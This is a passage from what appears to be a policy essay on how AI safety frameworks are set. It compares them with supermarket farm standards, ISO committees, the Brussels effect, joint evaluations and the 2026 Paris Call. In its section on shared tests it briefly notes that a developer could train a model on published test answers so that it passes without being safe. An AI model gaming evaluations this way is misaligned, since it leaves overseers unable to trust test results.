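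Another similarity is that private companies wrote both the farm standards and the AI safety frameworks. But the supermarkets bought vegetables rather than growing them, so they had nothing to gain from driving small farms out of business. Thousands of smallholders lost their place as suppliers anyway. A standard can therefore exclude small producers even if the companies writing it do not want it to. Leading AI developers compete with smaller labs, so unlike the supermarkets, they have a motive to exclude them.

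AI developers, however, do not have the supermarkets' power as buyers. Banks, hospitals and governments buy AI models, and no group of them controls close to 85% of the market or demands a single certificate. Mistral has kept attracting money and customers without a public framework, and Cohere has done so with a framework that received a very low grade. Their position is closer to Uganda's, which could sell elsewhere, than to Zambia's. This could change, since EurepGAP took about eight years to go from a first draft to a condition of sale, and the first frontier safety framework appeared only in 2023.

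Many AI rules also exempt small firms, whereas EurepGAP applied the same control points to a farmer with half a hectare as to a large estate. The retailers had a reason, because pesticide on a bean is equally harmful whatever the size of the farm. A weak AI model cannot do everything that a frontier model can, so lawmakers can excuse its developer from most tests at less risk to the public. California does this for Alder, the invented lab with $40 million in revenue. Europe's code is closer to the farm standard, because its threshold does not depend on revenue and Alder's model is above it.

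Finally, the Kenyan growers who stayed in the scheme usually had an exporter that paid most of the running costs because it needed their beans. A small lab would rarely have a customer like that. A bank has little reason to pay for Alder's safety tests when it can buy a model that its developer has already tested.

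## What decides who makes a standard and who takes it

Kenyan growers had to accept the supermarkets' farm standard or lose their best customers, while Cohere left out five of the nine elements in the leading developers' template and kept selling. Two theories that began outside AI help to explain the difference. One is about private bodies where companies negotiate technical rules, and the other is about how one government's rules spread abroad through trade.

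### Early information and a single voice

In *Standards for global markets*, the political scientists Büthe and Mattli (2010) studied the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, two private bodies that produce about 80% of international product standards. Their committees settle the scope of a standard before the details and rarely reopen a settled question, so a firm that hears about a standard late can argue only about details. Each country has one member body, and the other members try to accommodate its objections if it gives technical reasons and its country's firms back it.

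Büthe and Mattli argue that a country's influence depends on how well its own institutions suit international standard-setting. Most European countries have a single standards body, which passes news of international drafts to firms and works out a common position. The United States has hundreds of competing bodies, which sell their own standards and share that news only with members. American firms should therefore hear about drafts later and find it harder to agree on a common position, even though their country is as powerful as Europe.

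The two researchers tested this in 2001 and 2002 by surveying firms in five industries in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the UK. They received 1,385 responses, a response rate of 32%.

| Survey answer | American firms | European firms |
|---|---|---|
| Expect more standards to be international | 87% | 95% |
| Want standards to be international first and foremost | 52% | 93% |
| Usually know about a new standard by the last stage at which they can change it | Under 70% | 83% |
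| Consider early involvement important when they succeed in changing a standard | 73% | 79% |

A European firm was also about seven percentage points more likely to take part often than an otherwise identical American one. A firm's size made no difference once the researchers controlled for other factors, including whether its staff had served on standards committees before. Large firms can probably spare staff for committee work more easily, so the result may hide part of their advantage.

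In accounting rules, the two sides' positions are reversed. *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011), Büthe and Mattli's summary of their later book, says that American institutions are the better organised in finance and that American interests tend to prevail there. National power alone cannot easily explain why the same country wins in one field and loses in the other.

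The theory fits the first AI frameworks less well. Büthe and Mattli distinguish standards set by a recognised committee from specifications that companies write separately and that then compete for users. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind began as separate company specifications, so smaller labs had no committee to join. The theory is more useful for the drafting of Europe's code and for the standards body that Hassabis proposes. There the leading developers would have both advantages, since they know the tests before anyone else and already work out common positions in the Frontier Model Forum. Smaller labs do not appear to have a comparable group.

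### How one jurisdiction's rules spread

The legal scholar Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, describes what she calls the Brussels effect, in which companies follow European rules even outside Europe. She gives five conditions for it:

- The jurisdiction has a large market that foreign producers cannot easily replace. American carmakers sold almost no cars in the EU, so its rules on scrapping vehicles barely affected them, but Korean and Japanese carmakers adjusted.
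- Its regulators have the expertise to write rules and the power to enforce them, including by shutting out companies that disobey.
- It prefers strict rules, since a product that meets the strictest rule can usually be sold everywhere.
- It regulates something that cannot easily move away. Consumers stay where they are, while investors can take their money elsewhere.
- Companies find it impossible or too expensive to keep different versions for different markets. Bradford calls this non-divisibility.

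In the interview *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) says a jurisdiction must meet all five conditions. She adds that governments may also copy European laws, partly because local companies that already comply want their competitors to face the same costs.

For AI, the fifth condition is the most disputed. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) describe both sides in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. One argument is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give the full documents only to its European customers. The other is that the safety measures in Europe's code apply to the model itself, which makes separate versions too expensive. Each argument could be right about different duties. A model trained to refuse requests for help with a weapon will refuse them in Brazil too, but an incident report to the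 AI Office does not help Brazilians.

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) expected parts of the EU's AI Act to have a Brussels effect, especially among large American companies. The evidence since then is thin. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found that Peru had passed laws resembling the AI Act and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar ones. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that providers' privacy policies still used GDPR vocabulary, but only Mistral's explicitly mentioned the AI Act. Privacy policies are a weak test, though, because they are unlikely to cover safety measures such as tests for biological weapons.

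In *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, Crum (2025) expects governments to watch one another and copy selectively, because nobody yet knows which AI rules work. South Korea fits this description well, since its AI law combines European, American and domestic rules.

### Six conditions for AI

Bradford's last three conditions mostly describe the rule and the thing it regulates. To compare labs and countries, it helps to ask what each party has. The two theories suggest six conditions:

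1. **A large market.** A party with many customers can set terms for companies that want to sell to them.
2. **A capable developer of its own.** The first company to build a type of model also learns first how to test it, which is an early form of the information Büthe and Mattli describe.
3. **The ability to run evaluations.** ISO committees can overrule an objection that has no technical reasons behind it, and a government that cannot test a model will struggle to supply them. Sengupta (2026), in *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure*, lists nine countries and the European Commission as members of an international network of AI safety institutes. Kenya is one of them, though Sengupta notes that members' abilities remain unequal.
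4. **An alternative.** A buyer can turn to another supplier or an open-weight model, and a seller can look for customers who do not ask for the standard.
5. **A seat while the text is still open.** Someone who arrives later may be able to change only details.
6. **A law or purchasing rule that refers to the text.** This turns advice into a condition of doing business.

The sixth condition can affect companies outside the law's territory. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), which draws on evidence from four African countries, distinguishes legal duties from pressure through contracts, market access and reputation. A software firm in Nairobi might have to give a German bank its test records because their contract requires it, even if the Act does not apply to the firm.

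### The cases compared

The ratings below are judgements about the party in the first column. For a lab, "own developer" means its models are at or near the frontier. The last condition covers any law, official order or buyer's demand that gives force to the standard.

| Case and party | Large market | Own developer | Can evaluate | Alternative | Early seat | Law or buyers | Who made it and who took it |
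|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary frameworks: Cohere | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Leading developers made it, Cohere took some of it |
| US state laws: a newly large lab | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | States made it from developers' practice, the lab would take it |
| EU code: Europe | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Europe made it, using the developers' method |
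| EU code: Mistral | No | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Europe made it, Mistral took it with some say |
| Proposed standards body: Canada | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Not yet | Undecided |
| FRONTIER Act: a lab entering the top tier | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | Not yet | Undecided |
| Access to Mythos: Europe | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Anthropic and the US government made it, Europe took it |
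| National rules: China | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | China made its own |
| National rules: South Korea | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | South Korea made its law, partly from borrowed rules |
| Frontier frameworks: Kenya | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | No | Leading developers made it, Kenya bears the effects |
| Farm standard: Kenyan growers | No | Does not apply | No | Partly | No | Yes | Retailers made it, growers took it |

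### Why Europe and Cohere fit badly

Europe made the code but had to accept other people's terms for Mythos. Its market, its developers and its ability to test models were much the same in both cases, so none of these can explain the difference on its own.

Bradford's theory concerns companies that want to sell. Google wants European customers and will do a lot of paperwork to keep them. Anthropic was keeping Mythos from most customers, so Europe could not gain much by threatening to close its market. Once the US government barred foreigners from the later models, even a willing seller could not have supplied them to Europe. This suggests that a large market helps a government protect itself from unsafe products but gives it little power to obtain restricted ones.

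Cohere signed the Seoul commitments and Europe's code, yet Gomez attacks the companies whose ideas shaped both. These positions are consistent, because a company can sign a text without approving of it. The Seoul text let Cohere write a framework about its own priorities, so it gave up little by signing. Signing Europe's code gave it a place in the Signatory Taskforce, where it can argue for cheaper methods. Büthe and Mattli advise firms that "you have to play to win". Gomez's accusation of a cartel is about a later proposal, under which the leading developers could also agree on the pace of development.

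Gomez and Mensch have mostly made their criticisms separately, though. They compete for many of the same customers, which gives them a reason not to work together. If Büthe and Mattli are right, acting separately will reduce Gomez and Mensch's influence in any formal standards body.

### What a lab can change and what a country can change

A lab that dislikes a standard can change its product, for example by keeping a training run below the threshold. It can also move its business to another country, or change its release policy by delaying a model in one market or not publishing the weights.

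Companies can rarely avoid a market's rules by moving abroad if they keep their customers there. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of how companies might avoid the AI Act, quotes a passage that extends the Act to foreign providers whose systems produce output for use in the EU. But the study identifies a possible gap in copyright, where a company might train its model outside Europe and exploit uncertainty about how far European law reaches.

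Withholding a product is more effective. The Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* (2025) reported that technology companies were increasingly keeping new services from Europeans and blaming EU laws. A large company can afford this more easily than a small one. If Alder, the invented lab with $40 million in revenue, earned a quarter of that in Europe, leaving would cost it $10 million a year, many times the €240,000 estimated earlier for the code's basic tests. Mistral could hardly leave, since much of its appeal is that it is European.

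A government can change the law, pay for an evaluation institute, decide what public hospitals may buy, or even ban a model. But a country cannot leave the market the way a lab can, because criminals abroad could still use the banned model to attack its banks.

Most governments have also made little use of their power over developers. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules in twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, counting the EU as one. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required developers to have their models evaluated. South Korea requires risk assessment, which the study counts separately from evaluation. Almost none of the public bodies that evaluate models had the power to act on the results.

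This may reflect limited capability or a deliberate choice. Cai and Guan put capability first, because it limits which policies a government can carry out, and political aims second. But Anton Leicht, a critic whom Schwab and colleagues discuss, thinks these countries should focus on how people use AI, because the United States will not let others constrain its developers. A government that agreed with him would impose few duties on developers even if it had excellent evaluators.

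A country's interests can also differ from those of its own lab. Light testing rules might help Mistral sell models, while a French hospital that bought one might prefer strict rules.

### What the cases can separate

The cases support the sixth condition best. A standard written by powerful companies seems to bind others only when a law, an official order or a buyer gives it force. Kenyan exporters began trying to certify thousands of smallholders in 2003, shortly before European retailers made the farm standard mandatory for suppliers. Inflection signed the Seoul commitments but had published no framework by the end of 2025, with no known penalty.

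That condition helps to explain who must follow a standard but not who writes it. Expertise at an early stage seems to matter more for writing one than having a market or a model. METR has neither, yet it introduced the idea of these frameworks, and SaferAI and Concordia AI helped other organisations to write theirs. All three understood risk management or testing and were involved before the text was final. They could influence the content but not enforce it, so they still needed developers to adopt their work.

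Participants who lack such expertise, or the time to use it, achieve less. Civil society groups took part in drafting Europe's code, for example, but their own workshop was held too late to lead to more than minor changes.

Having a capable developer, being able to run evaluations and getting an early seat are much harder to separate, because the leading developers have all three. A company that trains frontier models has to test them, and governments invite it to meetings because it knows the results. China has nearly every condition in the table, so its case cannot show which of them mattered. Market size and law are also difficult to separate in Europe, since foreign companies obey the law to keep their European customers.

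The table has only eight observed outcomes for six conditions, and most come from disputes or from standards that spread. Companies have probably also written many codes that nobody followed, and including them would show how often a powerful author fails to set a standard.

Singapore could be a better test of whether the ability to evaluate models brings influence by itself. It has no frontier developer, but its safety institute led the joint evaluation of models in ten languages. If that ability is enough, Singapore should have more say over the network's shared testing methods than larger countries that do less testing. Nobody appears to have measured this.

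## Ways for smaller labs and countries to shape the frameworks

A smaller lab can try to reduce the cost of meeting a standard or to change what the standard requires. Kenyan vegetable growers had more success reducing costs, which they did through group certificates. Kenya's own scheme, KenyaGAP, still had to match what European retailers wanted. Smaller AI labs and countries without a leading developer have more options, several of which have been tried in other industries.

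### Duties that rise in steps

A legislature can add duties a few at a time as a lab grows, at little cost to the government. The American state laws instead start most duties at one revenue threshold.

Suppose a lab keeps 8% of its revenue as profit before safety costs, and a full safety programme costs $5 million a year. With revenue of $499 million, the lab makes about $40 million in profit. If the whole programme becomes compulsory once revenue reaches $500 million, the lab's revenue has to grow to about $562 million before its profit recovers. If the duties are phased in over five steps costing $1 million each, the lab needs only $12.5 million of extra revenue to pay for each step.

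Large jumps in requirements at a threshold can discourage growth. Many French labour rules start at 50 employees, and the economists Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen reported in 2016 that unusually many French firms stopped just short of that number. A lab could likewise keep a training run just below a computing threshold.

Banking shows the danger of light rules for medium-sized firms. In 2018 Congress loosened the rules for all but the largest American banks. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's review blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that the lighter rules had weakened supervision. If AI rules depend on revenue, a lab with little revenue could build a dangerous model while still under the lightest rules.

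To prevent this, a law could make the steps depend on test results as well as revenue. Every lab would run a cheap set of tests, and a worrying result would move it up a step whatever its size. Birch, the hypothetical lab with revenue of $80 million, would then pay for an uplift trial only if its results on the cheap tests were worrying. If it could not afford the trial, a public institute could run it.

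### Shared tests and documents

Labs can already share some of the work. In May 2024 the British AI safety institute released Inspect, free software for building and running evaluations, so a small lab does not have to write its own. METR's templates mean it does not have to write a framework from scratch either. These tools are probably the cheapest help available, but a lab still needs people who can interpret the evaluation results.

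Sharing the test questions is harder. A developer could train its model on published answers, deliberately or by accident, and the model would then pass without being safe. Good questions about making pathogens could also help someone make a pathogen. An institute could keep the questions secret and run the tests for any lab that asked, though it would need enough staff to avoid a long queue.

Shared tests also spread their makers' judgement about which risks matter. Cohere can use Inspect to write its own test for illegal discrimination, which it couldn't do with a finished set of biology questions.

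### How ISO and the European committees admit members

A lab that wants to change a formal standard has to work through a country. The members of the main international committee on AI standards, run jointly by ISO and the IEC, are national standards bodies. Cohere, for example, cannot join in its own name, but it can send an expert through Canada's national body. Each fully participating country has one vote, so a small country's vote counts as much as that of the United States.

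A standard normally goes through four stages:

1. Two-thirds of the participating countries that vote must approve the proposal, and enough of them must promise to supply experts.
2. A working group of experts writes a draft.
3. The national bodies comment, and the group revises the text.
4. The national bodies vote on the finished draft. It needs two-thirds of the participating countries' votes, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it.

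ISO says the whole process usually takes about three years.

In Europe, two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, run a joint committee on AI. Its members are national standards bodies, and those from larger countries have more weight in the final vote. American companies can take part through their European offices. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory reported that more than half of the people on the committee worked for companies or consultancies.

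In 2023, the European Commission asked this committee to write standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, by April 2025. The committee missed the deadline. The standards' wording matters because companies that follow an accepted standard are presumed to comply with the law.

Staff time is the largest cost for a small lab that helps write a standard. Assuming an engineer costs €120,000 a year, a fifth of their time for three years would cost €72,000, plus travel. Ten labs could share the cost, but they would have to agree on what their delegate should say. The EU already funds Small Business Standards, which sends experts to committees on behalf of small firms. The group can comment on drafts but cannot vote.

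Anthropic revised its policy eight times in about three years, so a list of tests fixed at the start of a three-year standards process could be useless by the end. A committee can partly avoid this problem by standardising slower-moving matters, such as what a report must contain, and leaving the tests to a document it can update faster. CEN also publishes workshop agreements, which any interested organisation can help write, often within a year. They are quicker because national bodies do not vote on them, but they lack the legal effect of a full standard.

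Smaller labs could ask for votes of their own in any new American standards body. FINRA, the brokerage regulator that Hassabis takes as the model for that body, reserves three board seats for representatives elected by small firms. The other members can easily outvote them on a board of more than twenty, so a small lab might gain more influence from a right to see draft tests early and to get written reasons when the board rejects an objection than from a vote. A lab of fifty people would also need the body to pay for its engineer's time, perhaps out of the largest developers' fees.

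### Joint tests by AI safety institutes

A country that cannot test models alone can share the work with others. The international network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has run three joint exercises with published results.

In the first exercise, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, and found that small differences in how each institute set up a test could change the score. The second, the ten-language test led by Singapore, also showed that people had to check the grades that AI models gave the answers. The third, in July 2025, covered AI agents, including whether they leaked private data or helped with fraud. Testers had to read the full record of an agent's steps because its final answer might not show a failure along the way.

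These exercises improved testing methods more than they restrained developers. They used models that were already on the market, and no institute could block a release based on the results. In late 2024, the British and American institutes did jointly test two unreleased models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. The developers gave them this access voluntarily, and Kenya had nothing comparable.

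Governments will not rely on each other's tests until they know that the same model gets roughly the same score wherever it is tested, whether in Nairobi or London.

### Recognising another country's scheme

If governments recognised each other's schemes, Cohere could pass a test in Canada and use the result in Europe and Japan. Canada could also decide how to run the test, for example by including Canadian French.

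Medical device regulators already share audits. Regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept reports from a single audit of a manufacturer's factory and procedures, carried out by an organisation they have jointly approved. Each country keeps its own law and decides for itself whether the device may be sold.

In 2023, Singapore and the United States published a table matching parts of Singapore's AI testing framework to parts of an American risk management framework. A company can use the table to reuse paperwork from one framework for the other, but neither government promised to accept the other's tests.

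If countries fully recognised each other's test results, a lab might choose the country with the most lenient testers. The medical regulators guard against this by inspecting the auditors. AI institutes could similarly retest a few models from each country and stop recognising a country's testing scheme if it kept missing serious problems. This would protect safety but limit how far any country could depart from the common method.

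### Conditions on what governments buy

A health ministry can refuse to buy a chatbot that fails a test in its patients' languages, usually without a new law. This approach suits a country such as Kenya, because the harms it worries about often come from systems its own institutions choose.

The American government has already used its purchasing to influence AI models, though for a different purpose. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". In December his budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts. The order shows that a government can quickly set conditions on what it buys and can easily use them for political ends.

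Purchasing conditions can also shut out small suppliers. Some cloud companies have spent millions of dollars getting the security approval they need to sell to American agencies, and a small firm has to risk that money before it knows whether it will win a contract. A health ministry could pay for the tests itself after choosing two or three finalists. Several ministries could also share one test, which would spread the cost and offer developers a larger contract.

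### Brookings's two amendments

A larger opportunity came in June 2026, when the chief executives offered the G7 leaders a standards forum at Evian. Brookings, a Washington research institute that receives donations from Google and Meta, wanted the leaders to accept the offer but change it so that governments and civil society helped write the standards, governments oversaw the process, and someone could enforce them.

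Unlike the chief executives, Brookings also called for standards for how companies behave in the market. These could require the largest companies to let other developers connect to their systems and obtain computing power. For a lab like Cohere, that might be worth more than an exemption from a safety test.

The institute's precedent for enforcement is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. A country that ignores the standards can end up on one of two public lists, which makes banks elsewhere wary of dealing with it. In a 2021 paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold estimated that being on the less severe list reduced the flow of foreign capital into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP.

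That enforcement is strong, but about 40 members write the standards that some 200 countries and territories have promised to follow. Many small countries are therefore expected to follow standards they don't write. Brookings's second amendment could put smaller countries in the same position in AI unless the first gives them seats.

Brookings's other precedent is the Basel Committee on bank supervision. Central bankers from a group of countries larger than the G7 founded it in 1974, though Brookings mistakenly writes that the G7 created it after the 2008 crisis. The committee wrote new capital rules after that crisis. National regulators then enforced them at home, and AI regulators could do the same.

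### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, governments, leading developers and smaller labs agreed on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by Emmanuel Macron, the French president. About 50 participants took part, many of them by video.

Official copies of the Paris declaration list different signatories. The Dutch version, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It lists nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn and Synthesia. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but adds a tenth company, Sakana AI. It also lists four civil society signatories,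 including SaferAI and Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero.

Six governments are on both the Canadian and Dutch lists of signatories. The three that are only on the Dutch list all attended the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). They may have signed after Canada published its list, which was still open to new names, or the Dutch may have counted participants as signatories.

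| Who | What they promised | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| All signatories | A common framework for evaluating frontier models, with non-sensitive results published in a standard format | No date, and no definition of "non-sensitive" |
| Developers | To disclose known risks, support independent evaluation, and be able to shut down models they control, even during training | Evaluation only where "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
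| Governments | Confidential channels for whistleblowers | Legal responsibility for large-scale damage, which they agreed to clarify without promising a law |
| All signatories | To share information about serious incidents | Whether to create a new body or system for this |

Smaller companies outnumber the leading developers on the list. One passage suits several of them, including Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which publish their models' weights. It calls for developers to preserve the benefits of open-weight development while dealing with people who remove safeguards from models. But the common framework will build on "existing frameworks", and the dangers it singles out are cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It leaves out discrimination, a concern of Cohere's. The published copies do not show who drafted which part, so the smaller labs' influence is hard to judge.

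*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The European Union, South Korea and India are not on the official lists either. Any common method would therefore have to win over several of the most important governments and companies.

CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, said the Call lacks enforcement power. Stanciuc points out that it sets no shared limits on risk, and Libnanews (2026) reports that the French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable or penalties. The Call is therefore weaker than the Seoul commitments of 2024, which set a deadline, though Mistral and others missed it.

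Supporters can answer that voluntary promises sometimes become law, as parts of the leading developers' frameworks did in California and Europe. Britain plans to make AI a priority when it chairs the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews. But Libnanews also reports that Japan's prime minister stressed that countries may monitor models in different ways. The public collection of tests and results would be an easier place to start, because a small lab could use it even if the governments never agreed on a law.

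### Closing a combined market to untested models

Governments could go much further and ban the sale of untested models. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises an article in which Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose this for countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU members. To sell in any of these countries, developers would have to pass tests before release and accept independent audits. The countries would also pool money for testing institutes and share incident reports. LaForge and Orr want them to agree on a plan in time for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

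An invented example shows why the countries would need to act together. A developer would lose $900 million a year in profit by leaving one country, but meeting that country's conditions would cost it $3 billion, mostly because the tests delay its new models everywhere, so it leaves. If ten such countries set the same conditions, leaving them all would cost it $9 billion, so it agrees to the tests. If seven of the ten then drop the conditions, leaving the other three would cost only $2.7 billion, and the developer can leave.

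The conditions would also apply to Mistral, which could not leave its home market as easily as Google could. Shared public testing could reduce Mistral's cost of meeting them, and the countries could exempt less capable models. Without such help, conditions meant to control American developers might harm their European competitors most.

### Whether middle powers have the leverage

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht argues against plans like this because the United States will not let others constrain its developers. If a European rule became a burden, a developer could ask Washington to intervene. Leicht accepts that Europe's privacy law spread abroad, but he thinks this happened because few politicians were watching, and that AI now gets far too much attention for officials to pass a rule unnoticed.

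He also thinks the attempt does harm. A country has limited influence in Washington, and if it uses that influence to seek a safety rule that benefits everyone, it has less left for its own trade or defence. Americans may also come to see AI safety as a European import and reject it.

Leicht wants middle powers to prepare for AI they cannot control by building defences against criminals who use it and planning for job losses. If American AI systems replaced Canadian workers, much of the income would move to companies in the United States, where Canada could not easily tax it. His approach does less for smaller labs, since it leaves others to decide the content of the frameworks.

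He concedes that countries supplying key parts of the chip industry have real leverage, though he thinks using it would be economic suicide. He also concedes that a middle power that became strong enough in AI might influence its development. Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025) describes a plan by Bengio and others for gaining that strength, in which mid-sized economies would build advanced models together so that they do not have to choose "between dependence and weakness". A country with its own model could also close its market to an American one with much less economic harm.

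### What evidence would decide it

In past disputes over technology, a single middle power has made a large company comply, but middle powers have also faced trade pressure from the United States. In August 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court blocked the social network X for defying its orders, and X gave in after about five weeks. In July 2025, President Trump cited Brazil's orders to US social media companies as one of his reasons for a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods. The month before, Canada had dropped a tax on large technology companies after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

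Brazil changed what X did within Brazil. LaForge and Orr want conditions set by other countries to change how developers test a model before anyone can use it, and Leicht says they cannot. A European Commission demand that a leading developer dislikes would be a clear test. If the developer changed its model for all customers, LaForge and Orr would have strong evidence. If it sold Europeans a separate version, Europe would have protected itself without changing what the developer does elsewhere. If the US government threatened tariffs and the Commission gave way, Leicht would be right.

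A developer might also have planned the change anyway. Internal documents, staff testimony, or a comparison with developers that do not sell in Europe could settle that.

No case has yet tested whether a group of countries would stay united. France hosted the Paris Call, but seven weeks earlier it had stayed out of an appeal by leaders of more than twenty countries for stronger human supervision of advanced AI, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Signing a declaration carries little risk, so the countries' behaviour after one of them faced a tariff would be much better evidence.

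To test Leicht's claim that preparation at home is the better use of money, a government could estimate how many attacks on hospitals it would prevent by spending €10 million on their defences, and how many it would prevent by spending the same amount on testing models before release. Nobody seems to have published such an estimate. Until someone does, a testing institute is a fairly safe choice for a middle power, because the country needs people who understand these models whether it wants to set conditions for developers or protect its own hospitals.
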